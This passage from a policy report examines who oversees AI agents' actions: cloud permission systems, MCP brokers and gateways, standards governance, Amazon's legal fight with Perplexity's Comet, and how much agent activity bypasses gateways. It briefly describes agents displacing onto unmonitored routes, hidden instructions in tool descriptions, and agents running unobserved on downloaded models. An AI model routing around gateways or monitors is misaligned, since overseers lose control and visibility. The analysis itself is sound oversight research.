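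Dickson also notes that the permission check covers only the gateway and running environment the customer names. It does not rule out the agent reaching another gateway. An auditor would therefore need an inventory of the company's gateways and network routes as well as the proof. Dickson credits AWS with documenting these assumptions carefully. Dickson also advises customers to log violations of new rules before enforcing them, and to keep a person involved in anything irreversible.

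AgentCore's limit on history-based rules may also be a problem. Each policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules, currently accepts 25 of them. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants to use Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. LoanLogics would have to express most of these as rules about single calls, divide them among several engines or persuade AWS to raise the limit.

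Customers may also find it hard to leave. AWS has not published terms for exporting Greenlight's policies, according to Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS. Dogwood is open source, so another company could read the rules. But AWS intends the public version for testing, and a rival would have to build its own trustworthy record of past calls before it could enforce the rules.

### Microsoft's and Google's versions

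Microsoft's Agent 365, announced in November 2025, gives administrators a register of their company's agents and controls what those agents can reach through Entra, the identity system that many companies already use for their employees. The register can include agents built on other companies' platforms, so Microsoft may have records of an agent that runs on a rival's cloud. In April 2026 Microsoft also released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS, sees as a gatekeeper much like AgentCore's rules.

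Google also announced in November 2025 that agents on its cloud could have their own identities in the permission system that customers use for staff and software. Its Model Armor service screens prompts and responses for hidden instructions and sensitive data. Unlike AWS's exact limits, this filter can detect attacks that no one has written a rule for, but it can also miss attacks.

All three companies attach agents to identity systems their customers already have. Amazon emphasizes formal proof the most. Microsoft's open-source toolkit ties customers least to the company's cloud, because they can run the software themselves.

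### OpenAI on Amazon's cloud

Until April 2026, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's models. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that ended the exclusivity, according to daily.dev's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and AWS CEO Matt Garman*. The next day, AWS and OpenAI introduced OpenAI's models, Codex and a new service called Bedrock Managed Agents on AWS.

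Amazon made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally available on Bedrock in July, at the same prices OpenAI charges directly, and added GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI (2026) reported in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. But they started from zero, so the growth rate does not show that customers use them more than Claude.

Bedrock Managed Agents, still in preview, divides the work between the companies:

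| Job | Who supplies it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | AWS |
| Loop | OpenAI, through the Codex harness | AWS |
| Commands | AWS, through AgentCore by default | AWS |
| Identity and permissions | AWS; the customer sets the limits | AWS |
| Log of actions | AWS | AWS |

Vaughan (2026) explains in *Bedrock Managed Agents Powered by OpenAI* that the agent's harness, memory and tools run on AWS's servers. If a customer instead points its own copy of Codex at Bedrock, AWS runs the model but the harness stays on the customer's machines.

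Bedrock Managed Agents requires both OpenAI's models and Amazon's cloud. The convention set out earlier assigns it to the model developers, but this is misleading for oversight. Every agent has an AWS identity and a log of its actions, and Amazon states that customers can use GPT-6 Astra without sharing their data with OpenAI. A regulator investigating one of these agents would probably learn much more from AWS than from OpenAI, which wrote the harness. OpenAI could still change how all these agents behave by releasing a new version of the model or the harness.

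AWS may also gain influence over the harness itself. In *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'*, Haranas (2026) reports that Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, spoke of an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI to build the next version.

### Investments and market shares

The cloud providers own stakes in the developers whose products they host. Devtake reported that Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, along with five gigawatts of computing capacity, and that the total could reach $40 billion. Amazon added $5 billion to its stake in Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $20 billion. Amazon has also invested about $15 billion in OpenAI and plans to add another $35 billion, according to NeuronFeed. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it.

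These investments weaken the rivalry between the first two outcomes. If a customer moves from AgentCore to Anthropic's own service, Amazon may lose gateway revenue but gain from its stake in Anthropic and from any computing Anthropic buys from Amazon. Amazon therefore has less reason to compete for every part of the action layer, and good reason to keep both developers' products on its cloud. The stakes also give competition regulators a reason to examine these partnerships.

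*AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes AWS as a $184 billion business. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at about 29% in the third quarter of 2025, with Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Those shares are over a year old and measure rented computing, not agents' actions. If cloud-hosted agents were divided the same way, orders to all three companies would reach about 62% of them. The true share could be higher, because large companies are especially likely to use the big clouds and to need formal controls on their agents.

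### Controllers or hosts

One reason to expect cloud providers to control these services is that companies already buy from them. Customers can count their use of OpenAI's models towards the amount they have already promised to spend with AWS. OpenAI (2026) advertised this, and also that customers could use their existing security controls and purchasing processes. A bank that has approved AWS as a supplier can add an agent under its existing contracts, while reviewing a new supplier might take months.

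A company's data is often stored with its cloud provider as well. An agent that reads millions of invoices stored on AWS can run there too, so the company does not need to give another provider's servers access to the whole collection. A company that uses models from several developers can also put all its agents behind one gateway.

Businesses also seem willing to pay for control. Millward reports that Morgan Stanley found corporate AI decision-makers name security and trust as the main limit on their spending, ahead of the return on it. The bank estimates that US companies with revenue of at least $500 million spend $34 billion to $46 billion a year on AI usage, and expects this to grow by about 30% in the next 12 months. A cloud provider that eases some of these concerns could earn more from the extra computing than from the gateway.

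The opposing argument is that the harness matters most and the developers write it. Altman told the newsletter Stratechery, as quoted by devtake, that it was "hard to overstate" how critical the connection between model and harness is. AWS already had AgentCore when it agreed to sell a service built around OpenAI's harness, which suggests that some customers wanted more than AWS's own parts. AWS also sells Anthropic's hosted service. If developers keep improving their harnesses together with their models, the cloud providers may compete mainly on price and reliability, as they do for other rented computing.

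AWS is more than a "mere host" in Bedrock Managed Agents. It runs the agents' loop, issues their identities and keeps their log, so it can cut an agent off without OpenAI's help. A cloud provider would be closer to a mere host if the developer kept the permissions and records on its own servers and rented only the machines.

For large businesses, developers will most likely write the loop while cloud providers control identity and permissions. Cloud providers are in a much weaker position with personal agents such as Dots, whose users have no cloud contract and may not know whose computers the agent runs on. Their position is also weaker with companies that spread their agents over several clouds. A company with agents on both AWS and Azure would probably have to write many of its rules twice and compare two sets of logs whenever something went wrong.

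## Independent brokers and shared standards

An independent broker offers a company one set of rules and one log for all its agents, whichever cloud or model they use.

### What a broker does with a tool call

Suppose a sales representative asks an agent to record a meeting in Salesforce, where the company keeps its customer records, and then email the customer through Gmail. The representative first logs in to both services and authorizes the broker to act on their behalf. The broker stores the access tokens and renews them when they expire. From then on, the agent sends its requests to the broker, which contacts Salesforce and Gmail.

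Arcade sells a service of this kind. According to Arcade's *The Enterprise MCP Gateway*, the service checks the user's identity with the customer company's identity system and tests each call against the company's policies. It makes the calls that pass and blocks the rest. For each action, it keeps one record of the agent, the user and the system involved, and sends these records to the company's security-monitoring software. An agent can take an action only if both the user and the agent are permitted to take it. For example, an agent that may only update customer records could not delete one for a sales manager, even if the manager is allowed to delete them.

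*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the mechanism in more detail for a free, open-source gateway from the company Tuskira. With each request, the agent sends a key and the name of a profile that determines which tools it may use. The gateway checks the key and then the profile. If the profile does not allow the tool, the gateway returns an error and logs the attempt, and the service never receives the call. Otherwise, the gateway adds the real credential to the outgoing request, much as Anthropic's vault and relay do. The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent, but it still checks every call because someone might manipulate the agent into calling a tool it was never shown.

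A careless set-up can undo much of this protection. If a company does not tie a key to a profile, whoever holds the key can request any profile. A thief who found a key meant for one harmless tool could then request a profile that can change source code. The demonstration version also stores the text that agents exchange with models, which may include confidential prompts and code, until the customer turns this off.

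Tuskira's gateway can store that text because it carries the agent's requests to models as well as its tool calls. The networking company ngrok now offers the same combination. Its *One URL and one key for all your MCP servers* (2026) announced on 2 December that agents could reach tools with the access key they already use for models. A broker that carries both can see almost as much as the harness does, while one that carries only tool calls can see that an agent emailed a customer but not the conversation that led to the email.

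Where the gateway runs also affects how easily an auditor can get its logs. Tuskira's gateway runs on the customer's own machines and does not require an account with Tuskira, so a regulator who wanted the logs would have to ask each customer. A broker that hosts the gateway could supply the logs of many customers at once. Arcade sells both arrangements, including a version for networks with no internet connection.

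### What customers pay for

Arcade lets developers start free and sells to large companies through demonstrations. It advertises single sign-on, permissions based on an employee's role, and full audit logs, which help a product pass a company's security review. Its named customers include the security company Snyk and the battery maker Duracell.

Much of what a broker sells is maintenance. Arcade offers more than 8,000 tools, and the services behind them keep changing. Arcade's *Changelog* (2026) lists several repairs and additions for a single day in July, including a more stable way to look up Slack messages and a secure way to unsubscribe from mailing lists in Gmail. A customer's engineers could write most of these tools themselves, but would then have to keep fixing them.

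Credentials also create work. If 500 employees each connect 20 services, the company has 10,000 authorisations to store, renew and cancel. Smithery, a directory and host for MCP servers, handles its users' logins and renewals and keeps their credentials in encrypted storage, according to AI Engineer's *AI agent integrations and MCP infrastructure*. A user can connect an account once and use it from several agents, including ones that run on competing models, which makes it easier to change models but harder to leave the broker.

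### How a common standard helps brokers and weakens them

Without a common standard, connecting 5 agent systems to 20 tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 connections. With a standard, each agent system and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 25. Adding a sixth agent system then takes one more adapter instead of 20 more connections. This helps small brokers a great deal, because a broker that supports MCP can serve customers who use Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor without building a separate product for each.

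However, a broker could have provided the same saving without a standard. Connecting all 5 agent systems and all 20 tools to one broker also takes 25 connections, and the broker can charge for the use of each. With MCP, customers get this saving free. A service can also publish its own MCP server, as Stripe does, so that agents can reach it without a broker. Brokers can still charge for work that MCP leaves to others, such as managing credentials and applying one company's rules across many services.

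Larger companies have started to add some of this work to products their customers already use. Many businesses run gateways for their APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program uses another). Google's gateway can now present these APIs to agents as MCP tools, as Pujare, Howell and Sjurseth (2026) explain in *Turn your REST APIs into MCP tools with Google Cloud API Gateway*. The customer adds notes to the API's existing description and does not have to build or run a separate server. Kong (2026), which sells API gateways that are not tied to a big cloud provider, introduced a similar feature in February. Both companies already hold the descriptions and login requirements of their customers' APIs, which a new broker would have to collect.

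Companies can also do without a supplier. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, now hosts a free gateway that handles tool calls, requests to models and messages between agents, according to its *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) reports that Uber built its own gateway for more than 800 MCP servers and 5,000 tools. The gateway finds Uber's internal APIs automatically, controls access to them and removes sensitive data. Few companies have as many engineers as Uber, but those that do would also pay a broker the most.

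### Who governs the standard

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. The AAIF began with three projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, a payments company, contributed goose, a program for building and running agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

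By 22 October 2026 the foundation had ten projects, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*. It added four that day:

| Project | Donor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Responses | OpenAI | A common format for requests to models |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | A common format for instructions, examples and scripts that help an agent with a task |
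| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | Makes it easier to change the system that manages sandboxes during training |
| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | A common way to manage sandboxes and connect agents inside them to other applications |

The foundation's top-tier members at its launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reported that each paid $350,000 and received a seat on the governing board and a say in the budget and the choice of new projects. The next tier costs $200,000 and lets a member nominate someone for a shared seat. Its 18 members at launch included Arcade and the identity company Okta. At these prices, the second tier would pay $3.6 million in total, more than the top tier's $2.8 million, despite having less influence.

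Five of the eight top-tier members sell leading models or large-scale cloud computing. Brokers therefore depend on a standard that their largest competitors help to govern. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer the project. The foundation holds the trademarks and leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers and to steering committees. Brokers also take part in those decisions. Arcade says it wrote MCP's specification for authorising tools and sits on the steering committees for security and governance.

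These arrangements probably prevent a takeover by one company. If Anthropic tried to change MCP to suit Claude, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would have a reason to object and the votes to do so. The arrangements offer less protection against changes that suit all the large companies. For example, all five gain if connections stay free and customers spend their money on models and computing instead.

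Open Responses shows that a standard can favour its donor and still help the donor's rivals. OpenAI modelled the standard on its own interface, so developers who already use OpenAI have little to learn and OpenAI has little to change. But the same format makes it easier to move a program from OpenAI's models to another company's.

MCP is a fairly neutral way of making connections, because a small broker can use it on the same terms as Google. That does not make the market around it neutral, since OpenAI, for instance, still decides which connectors ChatGPT offers by default. The top-tier members would give stronger evidence of neutrality if they backed standards for exporting session logs, agents' memories and permission rules, because these standards would make their own services easier to leave.

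### What the data reveal about use

Researchers have counted published MCP servers and downloads, but these counts do not show how many tool calls pass through brokers. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected servers published between November 2024 and February 2026 from GitHub and Smithery. Stein used a language model to remove entries that were not working definitions of a server, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, which Stein calls action tools. When 14 experts each labelled 100 tools, they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

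Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from the two main public libraries of software packages for JavaScript and Python. Action tools' share of these downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The number of servers that could carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The rise in action tools is less certain than the two percentages suggest. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to downloads. The data leave out the ready-made connectors that developers offer inside products such as Claude's app, so they reflect what programmers try out more than what office workers use. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many action tools can raise the share considerably even if agents seldom call them. The share probably did rise, though. Stein attributes the change mainly to tools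 for controlling browsers and computers, and the rise was even larger among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

Two of Stein's other findings suggest that brokers will not earn much from connections alone. Servers published by registered companies hold under 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. These companies include PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, which offer agents access to their own services. Servers have also become easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026.

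Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, studied both MCP servers and the projects that use them. By June 2026 they had collected 78,302 candidate servers and 16,165 software projects that seemed to use MCP. In the projects' configuration files, they found 9,200 entries that named a server, and they matched 5,975 of these to servers in their collection. Such an entry is better evidence of interest than a directory listing because a developer chose to set up the connection, but it does not show that an agent ever used it. The researchers have not yet tested how many of the candidates and matches are correct. Many may be wrong, since *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that only 43% of the servers listed in one large directory were valid, and 26% in another.

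Stein reports that thirteen MCP servers received 79.3% of the JavaScript downloads and another thirteen received 42.9% of the Python downloads. An auditor could therefore cover a large share of these installations by examining 26 programs. The auditor still wouldn't have access to the calls made through them, because most of these programs run on the user's own machine.

Hosting may be concentrated as well. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 servers over the internet and reached 76. Sixty-five of those 76 were on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects other companies' web traffic and rents out computing power. Sohail calculated a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, of 0.736. A monopoly would score 1, and anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated.

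That figure depends heavily on the sample, because 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, which hosts them all under one domain. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, as seems likely, only 9 of the other 20 are. The index for those 20 would be about 0.28, just above the threshold. Sohail took the measurements in June 2025, before many of the products described here existed. Cloudflare is probably an important host, but the data do not show that it carries most agents' calls.

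Sohail's more useful finding for oversight is that 63 of the 76 servers, including 53 of Smithery's 56, required a login before listing their tools. A malicious server can hide instructions to the agent in a tool's description, and an outside auditor can look for these only if the server lists its tools. Logins protect people's accounts but also block independent inspectors. A broker that already holds the credentials could inspect the tools itself, or could be required to let an auditor do it.

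### Who is buying the brokers

Several firms in this business changed hands in 2026. On 30 April Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large cybersecurity company, announced that it would buy Portkey, whose gateway was handling trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month. Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase on 29 May and made the gateway a central part of Prisma AIRS, its product for securing AI systems. It did not disclose the price, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To Acquire AI Gateway Startup Portkey*.

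Portkey's history illustrates how hard it is to earn money from a gateway alone. NAND Research's *Palo Alto Networks Portkey acquisition anchors its agentic security stack* reports that Portkey made its core enterprise gateway free to attract customers. It then raised $15 million in February 2026 and agreed to be bought by Palo Alto Networks ten weeks later. Portkey may just have received a good offer, but a free gateway is easier to sustain inside a company that already sells security products to more than 70,000 customers.

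Anthropic agreed in May to buy Stainless, which makes tools for building MCP servers, according to Orrick's *Anthropic acquires Stainless* (2026). Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic, presented the purchase as a way to extend what Claude can reach. Stainless supplied developers who build connections, so it was not a typical broker. Since MCP is open, others can still build servers, but the purchase gives Anthropic more of the expertise in building them.

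Brokers are also buying each other. In August, Arcade, which serves large companies, bought Smithery, a popular directory for developers. On 30 November, Prefect, which sells workflow automation software and has its own MCP gateway, announced that it had bought ThruWire. Lowin (2026) wrote in *Prefect acquires ThruWire* that Prefect wanted ThruWire's checkpoint technology for governing agents.

Only one of these four deals made a firm part of a model developer, and none made one part of a large cloud provider. Four deals are too few to establish a trend, and there were probably others that year, but they suggest that the independent part of the market could survive even if most start-ups that sell only a gateway do not. Portkey's gateway still counts as independent under the rule set out earlier, because Palo Alto Networks customers can get it without having to use a particular model or cloud,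 though they may have to buy it together with other security software.

Brokers have the best prospects with companies that use several models and clouds but cannot build their own gateway the way Uber did. Even at those companies, brokers will carry only the calls that customers route through them. By February 2026, half of the downloads in Stein's data were for general-purpose tools such as browser controls, which let an agent use a website directly.

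## Services that admit or refuse agents, and actions that no intermediary carries

An agent that controls a browser can shop on a website without a broker, but the website's owner can still block it. That power limits model developers and cloud providers as much as it limits brokers. Agents can also bypass most of these companies, for example by running commands on their user's own computer.

### Amazon's fight with shopping agents

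Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can carry out tasks such as finding and buying a phone charger. Rijo (2026) describes how it works in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser itself then contacts Amazon, so Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, under the customer's account.

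Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon's lawyer then wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, accusing the company of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). In November, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

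Amazon's main complaint was that Comet did not identify itself. Perplexity replied that customers' passwords stay on their own machines and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity's criticism has some merit, because Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore and offers its own shopping assistants. But keeping passwords on the customer's machine does not settle the privacy question, because Comet can send pictures of private account pages to Perplexity.

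In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered them with the customer's permission but without Amazon's (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

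The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the customer was the one accessing them. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose people to criminal charges for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

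The ruling depends on the browser running on the customer's machine, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently about an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers. OpenAI's Dots work from cloud computers that OpenAI supplies, so the ruling might not protect them. If other courts follow the ruling's reasoning, developers will have a legal reason to run shopping agents on their users' machines, where cloud providers and brokers see less.

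The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won a similar argument about hacking law in 2022. But the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, adding a claim under contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The dispute is now back before the trial court, which has not yet decided the contract question.

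Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before it filed its court case, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them, but Amazon objects to Muse storing them at all.

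Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it argues should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works less well for a customer who already has an Amazon account and wants help using it. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon's large investment in OpenAI has evidently not secured access for OpenAI's agents.

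### Charging for entry and rationing data

Meta has kept rival AI companies out of WhatsApp, its messaging service. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to message their customers, and that people could find the assistants elsewhere.

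Competition authorities suspected Meta of using WhatsApp's popularity to favour its own assistant. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month, and in February 2026 told Meta that it also intended to impose interim measures. In March Meta offered to admit rival assistants to WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months in return for a fee.

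A fee can keep rivals out almost as well as a ban. If a service charged five cents per message, a user who receives 20 answers a day would cost the assistant's developer $30 a month, more than many people pay for a subscription. A regulator that orders a service to admit agents may therefore also have to examine the fee.

Salesforce, which owns Slack, restricted access to data instead. In May 2025 it changed Slack's terms to stop outside companies from copying customers' messages in bulk or keeping long-term copies. It also limited new commercial apps outside Slack's marketplace to reading 15 messages a minute from channel histories. At that rate, an app would need about 46 days to read a million old messages. Apps that customers build for themselves are exempt.

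Salesforce said the change would protect customers' data. Its critics, including the search company Glean, replied that the messages belong to the customers, who should be free to choose which AI products can search them. Slack has since offered approved partners an interface that answers searches one at a time. This reduces the number of copies of messages that could leak. It also gives Slack a record of what each outside agent searches for and a way to block that agent.

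### How a website recognises an agent

The simplest method is to ask agents to identify themselves or stay away. Software can name itself in a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Perplexity declined to do this for Comet's assistant, and a program can also give a false name. Website owners can also publish a file called robots.txt that tells named programs to stay away. Amazon used this file against two more of OpenAI's programs in November 2025, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT's users, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). But EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding and that programs can ignore it.

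Signed requests provide better evidence. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software uses the private key to sign each request, and the signature covers details such as the website's address and its own expiry time. The website checks the signature against the public key. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

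If agents sign their requests, a shop can record which company's agent viewed each page and placed each order. It can then limit one company's agents, charge for their access or complain to the right person when something goes wrong. A signature does not show what the user asked for or why the agent chose a product. It also does not distinguish between agents from the same company unless the company adds more detail.

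If an agent doesn't identify itself, the website has to infer what it is from its traffic, such as how fast it moves between pages and which network it comes from. Even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a shop's million daily visits, and the detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of human visits. If the shop blocked every flagged visit, it would block 9,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people.

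Shops therefore have good reason to want agents to identify themselves, but agents have little reason to do so if shops will then block them. A shop that admits declared agents on reasonable terms will probably have better records than one that refuses them all.

Some developers have responded to refusals by working with retailers. The Information reported that many websites treated the early browser agents as bots and blocked them, and that the agents that got through often made mistakes when shopping. OpenAI then worked on a checkout inside ChatGPT that exchanges product and order details mainly through retailers' own interfaces. This way, retailers know that an AI product is involved and can set the terms.

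### Why developers let agents act directly

Much agent activity never reaches a website that could refuse it. A coding agent can read files, edit them and run tests without MCP, by typing commands into the command-line interface (CLI), a text window on its user's computer. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 14 points.

Much of the command line's appeal is convenience. The basic commands are already on the computer, and models have seen millions of examples of them in training. They are also fast. MCP adds 50 to 200 milliseconds to each call, according to Malik and colleagues at Microsoft. The delay is noticeable when an agent reads one file, but 20 calls would add at most four seconds, which is little compared with the time the model spends working.

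Saving tokens used to be a stronger reason to use the command line instead of MCP. An MCP server for GitHub may offer 80 tools, and an agent that loads every description at the start reads about 55,000 tokens. Newer gateways show the agent only two general tools, one for looking up other tools and one for running them. An agent that needs two of the 80 tools then reads about 1,570 tokens. The command line can also use more tokens than expected, because an agent working alone has to interpret untidy output and retry failed commands. The researchers estimate that such agents can use three to eight times as many tokens as idealised figures suggest.

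Agents are harder to control when they act directly through the command line. An agent with unrestricted access can do almost anything its user can, including reading passwords stored on the machine, and may leave only a list of commands as a record. An MCP server can offer a few permitted actions, keep the password hidden from the agent and log who did what. Malik and colleagues prefer MCP on nine points and the command line on three, with two ties. They recommend the command line for local work, and MCP for live company data, outside services and teams of more than about five people.

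Their comparison somewhat favors MCP because it sets a properly configured MCP server against an unrestricted command line. A sandbox with limited network access and a separate vault would remove some of the difference. The researchers explain why the direct route is attractive, but they did not survey developers to measure how many take it.

An agent may have several routes to the same resource. In Stein's example, ChatGPT could reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser in which the user has logged in, or by running code with an access token. If a company puts only the Drive tool behind a gateway, its employees' agents may switch to the browser. This movement from an overseen route to others is called displacement. It can make a new control look more successful than it is, because the gateway's log will show fewer risky calls whether agents have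 stopped taking risks or have switched routes.

### Agents on downloaded models

With Comet and most coding agents, some company still runs the model and receives the screenshots or the output of commands. A company that uses agents can remove that observer too by copying a downloadable model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to its own machines and running them with a free harness such as goose. The model's developer then receives no record of what the agent does and cannot withdraw the copy. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

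Many users of downloadable models run them on computers rented from a cloud provider, which can shut the machines down, or pay a hosting firm to run the model, in which case the firm receives every prompt. The popularity of these models is therefore a poor measure of how many agents run unobserved.

### How much activity goes around the gateways

No one has counted agents' actions by route, so any estimate is rough. Stein cites research that found programming accounted for 58% of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. If programming makes up the same share of agents' actions, and agents carry out between two-thirds and nine-tenths of those actions through local commands and file edits, direct action in programming alone would account for 39% to 52% of everything agents do. Browser use would add to this.

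A reasonable guess is therefore that about half of actions pass through no gateway or broker, but anything from a third to three-quarters is plausible. The figures for local commands are assumptions, and tokens are an imperfect measure of actions. OpenRouter's customers may also program more than other people who use agents. Software work makes up 90% of the downloads in Stein's data, but those downloads overrepresent programmers. The share of agents running on downloaded models on their owners' machines is probably much smaller, because this takes suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. These owners may still include some of the people who most want to avoid oversight.

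The routes differ in who can still observe the agent:

| Route | Company running the model | Gateway or broker | Destination service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call through a gateway | Sees the call and usually the result | Sees the call and can block it | Sees the request, often knowing that an agent sent it |
| Command on the user's computer | Sees the command and its output | Sees nothing unless the network leads through it | Sees only commands that contact it |
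| Browser on the user's computer | Sees pages or screenshots | Usually sees nothing | Sees a customer's browser, unless the agent identifies itself |
| Downloaded model on the owner's machine | No outside company | Sees only what the owner sends through it | Sees any request that reaches it |

These differences determine coverage, which is the share of relevant agent actions that pass through operators someone oversees. If half of all actions bypass gateways and brokers, overseeing every gateway and broker would cover only the other half. If the three largest clouds carried 62% of that other half, matching their share of rented computing, orders to them would cover about 31% of all actions.

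Counting every action equally overstates the problem of actions that no intermediary carries, because most local commands, such as running a test or renaming a file, have little effect outside the machine. An action that affects other people, such as a purchase or an email, usually reaches a destination service whichever route it takes. For example, a downloaded model that buys a phone charger still has to deal with a shop and a payment company.

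The service may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Suppose a shop had to get a person's approval for agents' orders above $500. If it recognised only 60% of those orders as coming from agents, it could apply the rule to at most 60% of them. A rule that covers all customers avoids this problem. For example, Stripe's rule that refunds go back to the original payment method works equally well against a careless employee, a thief and an unrecognised agent.

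Destination services mostly do a different job from model developers, cloud providers and brokers, though control by them could be seen as a fourth outcome. Amazon, for example, can refuse an agent, but it does not run the agent's loop or see its work on other services. It can refuse an agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, on a rival's cloud or behind a broker, so its veto limits each of the other three outcomes without replacing any of them.

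A service comes closer to a fourth outcome when it shuts out other companies' agents and offers its own. Amazon has Rufus, an assistant that recommends products and manages shopping carts, so it could end up running the whole action layer inside its store. If most large services did the same, people would need a different agent for each one, and no single operator would have the complete record of a task that involved several services. Probably only a few very large services will do this, because smaller shops need the customers that outside agents could bring them.

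## What happened in the market for APIs

Large online services have previously let outside software connect, usually through their APIs, and later blocked it or charged for access. Most tool calls by AI agents also end at an API, so companies that built their business on other firms' APIs were in much the same position as today's agent brokers.

### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. For years, an app could read data about the person who installed it and about that person's friends, who might never have heard of the app. From November 2013, a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected data this way, and some of it reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. According to CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian legal clinic, only 272 Canadians installed the quiz, but Facebook estimated that the quiz may have received data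 on more than 600,000. Many were presumably friends of people in other countries who installed it.

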